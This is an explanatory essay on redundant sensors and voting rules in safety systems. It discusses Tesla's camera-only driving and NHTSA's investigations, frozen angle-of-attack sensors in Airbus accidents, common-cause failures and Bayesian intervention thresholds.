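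On the clear day, a well-weighted radar improves the estimate by only 2 per cent, which supports Musk's doubt that radar is worth the trouble. The simple average is two and a half times worse than the camera alone, so a poor fusion rule can lower safety. In fog, the radar cuts the error by three-quarters if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable and adjusts the weights, but it barely helps if the software keeps the clear-day weights.

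The answer to Musk's question therefore depends on the conditions, and a designer who keeps the radar has to build a way to detect them. Weighting also doesn't solve the bridge problem, because the radar is detecting an object that is not an obstacle, and the software has to determine whether to brake at all. Even then, staged braking means the software doesn't have to choose between the sensors immediately.

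Musk has accepted part of this, writing in private messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that he also argued that no such radar existed and that an ordinary one lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Lambert, a persistent critic of the decision, replied that high-resolution radars did exist, and says Musk did not respond to that point.

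If a good radar would help, disagreement between sensors is not harmful in itself, and the dispute is about how good a particular radar is. Musk's 2025 statement is much broader, since it also covers lidar, and it is hard to reconcile with the private statement.

### Cross-checks inside a camera-only car

A camera-only car still has more than one channel. Tesla's network combines images from eight cameras, then combines the results over time, which smooths out momentary inconsistencies. Where two cameras cover the same area, each provides some check on the other.

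Video also allows a geometric check on the network's estimates of distance and speed. If the image of the car ahead grows by 10 per cent in half a second, the gap has shrunk by about 9 per cent, and at that closing speed the two cars will meet in about 5 seconds. If the network also estimates that the car is 50 metres away and closing at 4 metres per second, which would take 12.5 seconds, at least one of its estimates is wrong. A programmer can write this check explicitly, or a network trained on video can learn the relationship.

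Tesla's engineers also looked for disagreements when they built the training data. They wrote more than 200 "triggers" that flagged moments for review, such as when two cameras disagreed or when the camera and the radar did. They then ran the new network silently in customers' cars and compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. When they labelled the video offline, they used radar data to verify distances and speeds. Karpathy explained that offline work has "the benefit of hindsight", so the software can combine sensor data without time pressure.

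So Tesla itself treated disagreement between radar and camera as useful information, but objected to resolving it within a fraction of a second while driving. That distinction is reasonable, but cars built without radar cannot supply these comparisons for later versions of the software.

Eight cameras cannot catch one another's errors when the same cause affects them all. Fog or dust can degrade several at once, and low sun can blind every camera that faces it. All eight also feed the same network. In the Williston crash, more cameras would only have given the same software more images of a shape it could not recognize.

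### The case for sensors that work differently

Waymo takes the opposite approach. Its fifth-generation robotaxi has 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard engineering, as saying that lidar and radar matter for safety "under all conditions". According to Crypto News Navigator, the next version will have only 13 cameras and four lidars but keep all six radars. Waymo seems to think it can use fewer sensors of a given type but still needs all three types.

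Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, makes the fullest case against relying on cameras alone in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He said the sensors are "not backups to each other", because each measures something the others do not and together they give a far better picture than any one alone. They also protect against simple physical problems, such as a leaf over a camera.

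Dolgov conceded that human driving proves cameras can be enough for some purposes, and he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for matching human drivers or building a product that assists them. He objects to relying on cameras alone in cars that must drive themselves and be much safer than people, because weak sensing makes safety stop improving too early. His objection does not apply to most Teslas, whose drivers must supervise them, but it does apply to the company's robotaxis.

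A designer who wants both kinds of sensor can build two independent systems, one that detects obstacles using only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. The car would brake if either system detected an obstacle. Engineers could test each system separately and would never have to merge a strong estimate with a weak one, but the car would brake for the false detections of both.

Waymo began offering some customers freeway rides without a driver on 12 November 2025, three months after Musk wrote his remark about highways, according to News Controller's *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025). The rides contradict his remark, since mixed sensors evidently do not prevent highway driving, but they do not show how often Waymo's sensors conflict or what harm the conflicts do.

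Differences between Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxi crash records are weak evidence about their sensors, because the companies also differ in software, maps, routes and years of experience. Electrek calculated from Tesla's own data that its robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Tesla's safety claims for its customers' cars are also weak evidence. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, complained to NHTSA that the company had used misleading statistics to claim that its driver assistance is far safer than human driving.

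### The phantom-braking investigation

If radar was the main source of false braking, removing it should have made false braking rarer. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022 because owners were complaining that it had become more common. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reported 354 complaints in nine months about an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers said the cars braked suddenly at highway speed, often several times on one trip.

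NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. It had counted 1,182 complaints from a population of 695,000 cars, none involving a crash or an injury (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

Losing 10 mph in three seconds is gentle braking at about 0.15 g, whereas losing 20 mph in one second is about 0.9 g, close to an emergency stop. NHTSA found that the slowing did not close the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause a collision, and rated the demonstrated hazard as low. The complaints concerned cruise control and Tesla's other driver-assistance features, which the agency distinguished from automatic emergency braking. They are relevant here because they raise the same question of whether software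 slows the car when it doesn't need to.

NHTSA's only statement on the effect of removing radar was that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the change to vision in mid-2021. The timing is consistent with an effect, since complaints began to rise in November 2021, six months after the first deliveries without radar. But neither summary includes a figure for comparable cars with radar, which is necessary for a before-and-after comparison.

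| Date or period | Complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2021 | 99 |
| By 16 February 2022 | 314 or 354 |
| By 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| By 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

NHTSA's two summaries differ on the February figure. The May figure comes from NHTSA's (2022) letter asking Tesla for data. Complaints more than doubled in the 11 weeks after the investigation began, even though Tesla released software in February and March to reduce the braking. NHTSA observed that complaints rose around public events, including a recall, the opening of the case and press coverage. Many owners were probably reporting earlier incidents.

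Complaints also miss most incidents. After including Tesla's own files and removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, nearly 22 for every complaint it had received. That is about 37 incidents per 1,000 cars, but a comparison with other cars would require a rate per mile, which cannot be calculated without the distance driven on driver assistance.

The later decline in incidents supports Tesla's case. NHTSA counted 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, when the cars still had no radar. Better software may have fixed most of the false braking, although owners may also have stopped reporting it.

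Soon after the investigation closed, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted from its reports why the cars had stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were reacting to something that was not there. Such a false stop would be far more dangerous than the brief slowdowns in the complaints.

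### The investigation of crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's other investigation concerns missed detections by Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's system for steering, accelerating and braking under the driver's supervision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

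On 18 March 2026 the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or presses for a recall. By then the case included nine crashes, and Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more. In October 2026 the case was still at that stage and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

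NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes failures of the "degradation detection system", software that Tesla introduced when it gave up radar. The software was supposed to detect when the cameras could not work properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the poor conditions, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

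This software must detect when the camera is unreliable, as in the fog case in the table of errors. Without a second type of sensor, it has to do this from the camera's own images, much as the radio altimeter on flight 1951 had only its self-test to detect a fault.

Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says a new way of reading the camera sensor, "direct photon counting", removes the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know which cars had it.

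Radar would plausibly have helped in some of these crashes, though perhaps not in the one that killed the pedestrian. NHTSA is investigating whether the system notices poor visibility and warns the driver in time, so Tesla could in principle satisfy the agency with earlier warnings, without adding radar or any other sensor. In 2024, however, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime.

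Nine crashes is a small number, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. There is also no comparison group of similar cars with working radar driven in the same fog.

### Comparing the two designs directly

In the comparison Tesla has made public, Karpathy said that the camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the earlier fusion system, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, so on this evidence the rates of false reports and missed objects both fell.

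Tesla compared a new network without radar, trained on a very large new set of videos, with an older system that used radar. The improvement could have come entirely from the new network. Testing the value of radar requires running the new network with and without it on the same roads, with the fusion software retrained for that network. Tesla also chose the test data, and the fleet-wide average could hide poor results in fog.

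According to NHTSA, a project it sponsored, which reported in 2011, validated radar, cameras and a combination of the two for automatic braking to avoid or soften rear-end collisions. This supports the modest form of Tesla's case, that one type of sensor can be good enough to be useful, but it doesn't show how much safety a second type adds.

Tesla may have better evidence. During the visibility investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Only the title is public, but Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. On 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA demanded the test records behind the document and any validation in poor visibility before and after the 2021 change. It also asked for detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, and for monthly mileage under each driving mode, which would let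 it calculate rates.

NHTSA also linked the two investigations by asking whether the system had started to miss more real hazards after each change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

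## Do the sensors fail independently?

Fog can block the view of all eight of a Tesla's cameras at once. Common-cause failures like this undermine every voting rule in the earlier sections, because voting reduces errors only if several channels rarely fail together by chance, and a shared cause makes them fail together far more often.

### What shared failures do to the error rates

Engineers often describe shared failures with a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables all the other channels. If β is 0.1, one in ten of a channel's failures disables every channel, and the other nine affect only that channel.

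The probability p that a channel gives a false signal then has two parts, a shared part βp and a separate part (1 − β)p. Under two-out-of-three voting, the system intervenes falsely if the shared cause occurs or if at least two channels fail separately. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.0001. The separate part is 0.0009, which gives about 0.0000024 when substituted for p in the formula 3p² − 2p³. The total is about 0.0001, more than 30 times the 0.000003 expected if all failures were independent.

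The table repeats the calculation for the other rules. It uses the earlier illustrative values, p = 0.001 for a false signal and q = 0.01 for a missed danger, and the same β for both.

| Voting rule | False intervention, independent | False intervention, β = 0.1 | Missed detection, independent | Missed detection, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.002 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
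| Two out of two | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Two out of three | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

With β at 0.1, no voting rule can make either error more than ten times rarer than it is with one channel. A fourth or fifth channel would change almost nothing, because the shared cause would affect it too.

Even a small fraction β of shared failures matters. Under two-out-of-three voting, shared failures are more common than independent failures of two sensors when βp exceeds 3p², where p is the probability that one sensor fails. That happens when β exceeds 3p, or 0.3 per cent for p = 0.001. The threshold falls as sensors become more reliable, to 0.003 per cent for p = 0.00001.

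Channels can also be dependent when none of them has a fault. Suppose that two cameras each miss 1 per cent of obstacles in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, that their misses are independent within each kind of weather, and that 2 per cent of driving is in fog. Each camera then misses about 2 per cent of obstacles overall. Both miss the same obstacle about 0.5 per cent of the time, rather than the 0.04 per cent obtained by multiplying the two rates, because nearly all the shared misses happen in fog.

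The beta factor is a simplification because it assumes that a shared cause affects every channel. In two of the cases below, a shared cause affected only two of the three channels. That is enough to defeat a majority vote, which then rejects the channel that still works.

### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors and no stall protection

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, on a check flight. The German charter airline XL Airways was about to return the leased plane to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage with water without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. The maintenance manual calls for adhesive tape over the gap at the base of each sensor, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Water got into two of the three sensors and stayed there. In flight, electric current heats the vanes but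 not the inside of the sensor bodies.

Soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, the water froze and both vanes stopped moving within about two minutes. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, recorded the frozen angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees (findings reproduced in Albright, 2016, *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*). Both angles were ordinary for cruising flight and agreed with each other, and the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

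Nearly 40 minutes later, the pilots improvised a test of the stall protection during the approach, at 3,000 to 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual calls for doing this test at 14,000. The captain slowed the aircraft and waited for the protection to activate. It never did, because the frozen sensors still showed the angle of attack they had measured during cruise. The third sensor was working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots.

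The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had moved the stabilizer fully nose-up while the aircraft was slowing. The aircraft then rolled and pitched so violently that the airspeed readings diverged, and the flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. The system dropped to its most basic mode, which has no automatic trim, and nobody trimmed by hand. The nose rose past 50 degrees and the captain lost control. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first stall warning. All seven people on board died, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*.

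The BEA attributed the accident to both the improvised demonstration and the ice. On an ordinary approach, the pilots would have kept their speed up and might never have learned that the protection was missing.

One comparison on board did reveal the fault, which two agreeing vanes had hidden. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight and by working backwards from the angle of attack. The second method reverses the lift calculation from the section on three sources. With the vanes frozen, the two estimates moved apart, and a cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight. But the crew did not notice the message, and the computers went on using the frozen readings.

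In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) describe their agency's water tests, which showed that a high-pressure jet can push a small quantity of water into a sensor, enough to block the sensor once the water freezes. The investigators also found that the watertightness tests for approving such sensors could use a different installation from the one on the aircraft. They did not think this contributed to the accident, but they called it a safety loophole.

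### The 2012 A330 and the plates meant to keep ice out

In 2012 all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 were blocked during a climb. According to *Max ogsa Airbus har hatt sine problemer* (2019), a press article reposted on the Norwegian aviation blog Grams luftfartsblogg, the airline was EVA Air and the sensors jammed at 5 degrees as the aircraft passed 11,000 feet. Nothing seemed wrong at first, but later in the climb the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection pushed the nose down.

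The delay occurs because the angle at which Airbus's computers start to intervene, called Alpha Prot, falls as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. A climbing airliner gains Mach number, so this limit can fall below a stuck sensor's reading. If the nose then drops and the aircraft speeds up, the limit falls further and the computers keep commanding nose down. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) warned that pilots might not be able to stop this even with the sidestick fully back.

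The suspected cause was the cone-shaped plates around the sensors. According to EASA's *Withdrawal Statement PAD 12-147* (2014), the plates were meant to shield the base of each probe from ice crystals. EASA had made them compulsory on A320-family aircraft in a directive that took effect on 23 November 2012, and dropped the requirement on 17 December. AVweb's *Airbus Pilots Warned Of Icing Problems* reported that Airbus was alerting the operators of more than 700 aircraft.

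EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2013-0023* (2013) gave A330 and A340 operators five months to replace the plates with flat ones. It lists the probes that the plates could surround, from two manufacturers, Thales and Goodrich. An airline that had bought sensors from both to avoid a shared fault would still have had the same plate around each one.

EASA had put a temporary emergency procedure for blocked sensors into the flight manuals. It applied only to aircraft with the conic plates, and airlines had to delete it once they had fitted flat ones. These rules made sense if the conic plates were the only cause of the blockages.

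### Lufthansa 1829: the computers reject the sensor that works

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829 left Bilbao with 109 people on board. The aircraft was an A321, a longer version of the A320, and it had flat plates. According to an interim report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other eight minutes after take-off, at about 19,500 feet and −35°C. The recorded angle of attack stuck at 4.5 degrees.

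The autopilot continued the climb for about seven more minutes. Just before 31,000 feet, the co-pilot saw the speed display behaving oddly and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft was at Mach 0.675, where Alpha Prot was 4.2 degrees. The frozen reading was 0.3 degrees above that, so the protection took over at once. The aircraft pitched from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down and descended at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot was pulling the stick up to three-quarters of the way back.

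The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. He then had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level. While the protection is active, the stick selects an angle of attack. Releasing it selects Alpha Prot, and pulling it fully back selects a higher limit called Alpha Max, which was 5.8 degrees when the descent began. Holding the stick partway back selected an angle that matched the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, so the computers stopped lowering the nose. Alpha Max also falls as Mach number rises. By this logic, if it had fallen below 4.5 degrees, even a full pull would have selected an angle below the frozen reading, and the descent would have continued.

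Two elevator aileron computers command the pitch of an A321. They compare each of the three angle-of-attack values with the average of all three and reject the air data unit whose value is too far from that average. Unless unit 1 or unit 2 has been rejected, the computers use only those two in their calculations, so the working third sensor had no influence on the protection when the nose went down.

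The comparison then made matters worse by favouring the frozen sensors. If they read 4.5 degrees and the third sensor correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5. The correct sensor is 2 degrees from the average and each frozen one is only 1 degree from it. When two of three readings are equal, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, so it always reaches the rejection limit first. On flight 1829 the computers rejected unit 3 about a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

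The pilots found no procedure in their handbook that fitted, probably because the 2012 one had applied only to aircraft with conic plates. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, but the rejection had caused the aircraft's fault display to point to sensor 3, the one that worked. The technicians therefore suggested switching off air data unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so at 08:36, saw no change and switched it back on.

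The aircraft had automatically sent the values of all three sensors to the ground at 08:11. At 08:52, technicians who had looked at the values wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Five minutes later, they wrote that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59, about 55 minutes after the dive began. The flight control system had already rejected unit 3, so it had only one unit left and changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. The nose-down command stopped, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

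The sensor manufacturer later examined all three sensors in the BFU's presence and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Ice inside a sensor leaves no trace once it has melted, so a clean examination on the ground is weak evidence of what happened at −35°C.

In December 2014 Airbus and EASA introduced a new emergency procedure, for aircraft with any type of plate, that tells pilots to switch off two of the three air data units. This deliberately disables the automatic protection so that a faulty majority of sensors can't trigger it. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) then ordered new sensors because EASA had concluded that certain models from two makers were more susceptible to bad weather than the latest Thales model. A final rule on the US Department of Transportation website requires new elevator aileron computer software on the whole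 A320 family, with monitoring that can better detect several blocked sensors at once.

### One fault, two opposite errors

Near Perpignan and over northern Spain, two vanes froze at almost the same angles, with opposite results. The XL Airways crew flew slowly, so the true angle rose towards the stall while the reading stayed low, and the protection did not act when the aircraft was in danger. The Lufthansa crew climbed and their Mach number increased, so the limit fell below the reading and the protection acted when there was no danger. A frozen vane can therefore contribute to either p or q in the table, depending on what the aircraft does next, so neither is a fixed property of a sensor.

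If two of three sensors are stuck on the same wrong reading, a two-out-of-three vote can cause either a false intervention or a missed detection, and the designer cannot choose which in advance. This weakens the common argument that a stricter voting rule reduces false interventions but increases missed detections.

EASA argued, in remarks quoted by Grams luftfartsblogg, that the Airbus events needed several sensors to fail, whereas a single faulty sensor seemed to cause the 737 MAX problem, which made the risk more likely. The agency added that the Airbus crews regained control by switching to another flight-control mode and landed normally, but this does not fit the Perpignan crash.

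EASA is right that a pair of failures is rarer than a single failure, but how much rarer depends on β. If each vane froze on one flight in 100,000 (an illustrative rate) and the vanes failed independently, two of the three would freeze on the same flight about three times in 10 billion flights. Airbus aircraft had at least three such events in six years. In each event the ice had a single cause, so the vanes' failure probabilities could not simply be multiplied.

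### Air France 447: when the computers notice the disagreement

An Air France A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board (BEA, 2009). Its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, had iced up near thunderstorms, so the computers handed control back to the crew. According to AVweb's *Source Reportedly Leaks Air France 447 Conclusions*, the aircraft stalled at 38,000 feet, and its angle of attack passed 35 degrees.

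Two other A330s ran into ice crystals within about three weeks of the accident, and both landed safely. Flight Safety Foundation's *Fly-by-Wire Protections Degraded* describes the flights, one from Miami to São Paulo on 21 May and one from Hong Kong to Tokyo on 23 June. The NTSB found that the captain's and standby airspeed readings on the Tokyo flight fluctuated together between 245 and 110 knots. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls went to alternate law. The captain's reading recovered after about three minutes, and the aircraft strayed only about 250 feet from its altitude. Japan's transport safety board (JTSB) reached a similar finding about a flight at 37,000 feet on which both pilots' airspeed indications failed for a time.

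A frozen vane sends a steady, plausible reading, so two frozen vanes agree. An iced pitot probe tends to produce erratic readings instead, so the computers can detect a fault, but they cannot determine the actual speed because the same ice has reached more than one probe.

The system therefore behaved as a fail-passive design should, and the crews had to take over, which two of the three managed to do. Even when a comparison reliably detects a shared failure, the aircraft still lacks the measurement, and the crew has to fly without it in the weather that caused the failure.

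### Copies of the same program

Redundant computers can share faults, as redundant sensors do. Two computers running the same program give the same wrong answer to the same inputs, so a comparison like the one between the 737 MAX's flight control computers can't detect a mistake in the program. On flight 1829, the averaging rule would have rejected the healthy sensor no matter how many computers applied it. The timing flaw behind the Qantas flight 72 accident was also in the algorithm, so running it on more computers would not have helped.

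A manufacturer can have separate teams write the program independently, which guards against mistakes that only one team makes. But the teams work from the same specification, so they inherit its errors, and more than one team may get the same difficult case wrong.

### Making the channels less alike

Buying sensors from different makers is the most obvious way to lower β, but the Airbus record shows its limits. EASA's 2015 directive required A320-family operators to replace any UTC Aerospace Systems (formerly Goodrich) sensors in the captain's and first officer's positions with the Thales model, but allowed a UTC sensor to remain in the standby position. An aircraft could thus carry two makes, but the computers normally calculate with sensors 1 and 2, which would be identical. If something froze both Thales vanes, they would outvote the UTC one.

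Putting one sensor of each make in the two main positions would give more protection against a shared fault, even if one make were clearly worse. Two good sensors that each freeze on one flight in 1,000, with a β of 0.1, freeze together on about one flight in 10,000. If a good sensor is paired with one that freezes ten times as often, and the two are truly independent, they freeze together on one flight in 100,000. However, the worse sensor would freeze far more often, so the computers would have to deal with many more disagreements. EASA gave the Thales sensor's better resistance to the weather as its reason for the order and did not discuss diversity.

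Placing sensors in separate locations helps when the cause of failure is local, such as a bird strike or a damaged cable, but not when it affects the whole aircraft. The two sensors that froze near Perpignan were mounted symmetrically on opposite sides of the fuselage, and the same rinse reached both.

That rinse also shows why maintenance belongs on the list, since a single job put water into two sensors on the same day. If different mechanics serviced the channels on different dates, a repeated mistake would be less likely to reach all of them before someone noticed. Calibration needs the same care. If the repair shop that miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor had made the same error on the aircraft's other one, the two would have agreed on a wrong value.

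Measuring with different physics makes failures more independent, because the second measurement need not pass through the same ice, water or plate. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, tested this at DLR, the German aerospace centre, with flight data from its own A320. They point out that even a single vane that freezes in steady cruise can go unnoticed for a long time, because the others hardly move either. Inertial sensors sit inside the aircraft, away from the weather.

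Besides the two ways of calculating the angle of attack described in the section on three sources, researchers examined a check on its rate of change. When an aircraft pitches up or down, the inertial sensors measure its rotation and acceleration, which together determine how fast the angle should be changing. A frozen vane shows no change. The check doesn't require the correct angle, so it avoids some of the uncertainty about weight and lift. It can't detect a frozen vane in steady flight, because a healthy vane is also still then.

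Checking a vane against an angle of attack calculated from other sensors can produce false alarms. Raab and Fezans tested for this by running their checks on flights with healthy sensors, including violent test manoeuvres. In one manoeuvre the aircraft pitched at almost 10 degrees per second. The vane is nearly 10 metres from the accelerometers near the aircraft's centre, and that distance alone made the angle at the two places differ by about 1 degree. Software that ignored the difference could reject a good vane. Gusts cause a similar problem because the calculation usually has to assume steady wind.

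### How to find out whether two sensors are independent

Engineers can test independence directly by counting how often each channel fails and how often both fail on the same occasion, then comparing the joint failure rate with the product of the individual rates. During the Lufthansa investigation, the BFU collected operators' analyses of how often single vanes had shown a constant value in flight. The analyses used different algorithms, and the bureau did not fully know how they worked. Its interim report left the probability of another such event for further investigation.

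Showing that β is small requires records of many failures. If one sensor fails 300 times and the other never fails with it, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that β is below 1 per cent, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. In the earlier example, shared failures begin to dominate when β reaches 0.3 per cent, and showing that β is below that level would take about 1,000 failures without a single shared one. Good sensors fail so rarely that only the records of a whole fleet could include that many failures.

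Laboratory tests can find a shared weakness sooner than fleet records can, if both sensors are installed as they are on the aircraft and exposed to the same stress. For example, hosing, freezing and vibrating two vanes side by side would show whether they stick at the same point. But these tests cover only the causes that someone thinks of, while fleet records also include failures from unexpected causes.

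Whether a car's radar and camera fail independently depends on how often the camera misses an obstacle that the radar has also missed. If the camera misses 20 per cent of all obstacles at night but 50 per cent of those the radar misses, the failures are not independent, and a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle will miss two and a half times as many obstacles as multiplying the two miss rates predicts. Measuring this requires another source of data on what was on the road, such as a lidar survey, because neither sensor records the obstacles that both miss. The rates must also be measured separately for clear weather, rain and fog, because an average over all driving would hide the conditions in which the two sensors fail together.

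## How many missed detections is one false intervention worth?

Engineers who have measured how often their sensors fail, separately and together, still have to decide how much evidence justifies acting. That depends on how much harm a missed detection does and how much a false intervention does.

Let P be the probability that the danger is real, given the sensor readings. Let F be the harm from a false intervention and M the harm from a missed detection, both in the same unit, such as expected injuries. Acting does harm only if there is no danger, so the expected harm from acting is (1 − P)F. The expected harm from not acting is PM. Acting is better when PM is greater than (1 − P)F. Adding PF to both sides gives P(F + M) > F, so the system should act when P is greater than F / (F + M).

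If a false intervention and a miss are equally bad, the probability threshold for intervening is one half. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1 per cent. M, the harm of a miss, includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. If braking would cut an impact from 39 mph to 35, M is the difference in harm between those two impacts.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The system should act when the odds of danger, P / (1 − P), exceed F / M.

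### One alarm or two

Suppose that danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and that a sensor's alarm is 1,000 times more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Before any alarm, the odds of danger are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies them by 1,000, giving odds of 1,000 to 9,999, or a probability of about 9 per cent. Even with this good sensor, ten alarms in eleven are false, because danger is absent far more often than it is present. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 1,000 again and raises the probability to about 99 per cent.

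If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false intervention, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and one alarm is more than enough. If a miss is only 5 times worse, the threshold is about 17 per cent, and the system should wait for the second alarm. The decision to wait changes when a miss is about 10 times worse, so a designer often needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is.

A second sensor that has not reported yet is different from one that has looked and found nothing. Suppose each sensor detects 99 per cent of real dangers. If one gives an alarm and the other looks and finds nothing, the odds that the danger is real fall about a hundredfold.

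| What the sensors have reported | Probability of danger | Act if a miss is at least this many times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| One alarm, the other sensor silent | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| One alarm, the other sensor yet to report | 9% | 10 |
| Two alarms | 99% | 0.01 |

A system that can wait has a third choice, which is to hold back now and decide again in a moment. Waiting adds only the harm caused by the delay. For a car, that harm is close to zero until the car nears the last moment when it can still stop in time, and then the threshold for braking falls.

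The 99 per cent also depends on the sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that each sensor always detects a real danger and gives a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000, and that a tenth of those false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors. The two then give a false alarm together on about one occasion in 10,000, as often as real danger occurs, so two alarms would mean danger only about half the time.

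### Why a brake and a nose-down command can follow different rules

In automatic braking, M is usually much larger than F, so the threshold is low and one credible sensor can justify acting.

For MCAS, a false activation is worse than a missed one, because the original version's false activations could destroy an aircraft that flies safely without the system. If a false activation is 1,000 times worse than a missed one, the system should act only when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 99.9 per cent. Even two independent alarms from the sensors in the example would not reach that probability.

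Boeing therefore needed to do more than make MCAS use the second sensor. It also limited the force and repetition of MCAS commands, which lowers F, the harm from a false intervention, so the system needs less certainty before it acts.

The rarity of the danger also matters. If the danger were present in one decision in a million, one alarm would raise its probability to 0.1 per cent and two would raise it to 50 per cent. On a fly-by-wire Airbus, a missed detection and a false intervention can both be disastrous, so moving the threshold only exchanges one serious harm for another. Better evidence, such as a third source, is then worth more than a better threshold.

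### Weighting each sensor's vote

The analysis so far has assumed that all sensors are equally reliable. When they are not, the Chair-Varshney rule combines their yes-or-no reports by weighting each one according to the sensor's reliability. As before, p is the probability that a sensor signals when there is no danger, and q is the probability that it stays silent when there is danger.

1. Start with the odds of danger before any sensor reports.
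2. For each sensor that signals danger, multiply the odds by (1 − q) / p.
3. For each sensor that stays silent, multiply them by q / (1 − p).
4. Act if the result is greater than F / M.

Engineers usually take logarithms, so that the multiplications become additions and each sensor contributes a positive or negative weight.

In the night-driving example from the section on braking with one sensor, the car's radar misses 1 per cent of obstacles and its camera misses 20 per cent. We also assume that the radar gives a false signal in 1 per cent of decisions without danger, that the camera does so in 0.1 per cent, and that danger is present in 1 decision in 10,000.

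| Radar | Camera | Probability of danger | Act if a miss is at least this many times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 89% | 0.13 |
| Alarm | Silent | 0.2% | 500 |
| Silent | Alarm | 0.08% | 1,240 |
| Silent | Silent | 0.00002% | 5 million |

An alarm from the radar alone is more likely to be real than one from the camera alone, even though a camera alarm is stronger evidence in itself because the camera gives fewer false alarms. The radar hardly ever misses an obstacle, so if it detects nothing, that is strong evidence against a camera alarm. A radar alarm is less doubtful when the camera detects nothing, because the camera misses one obstacle in five at night.

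The rule also shows when each simple voting scheme is right. If a miss is 100 times worse than a false stop, the car should brake only when both sensors signal. If it is 1,000 times worse, the car should follow the radar and ignore the camera. If it is 2,000 times worse, a signal from either sensor is enough.

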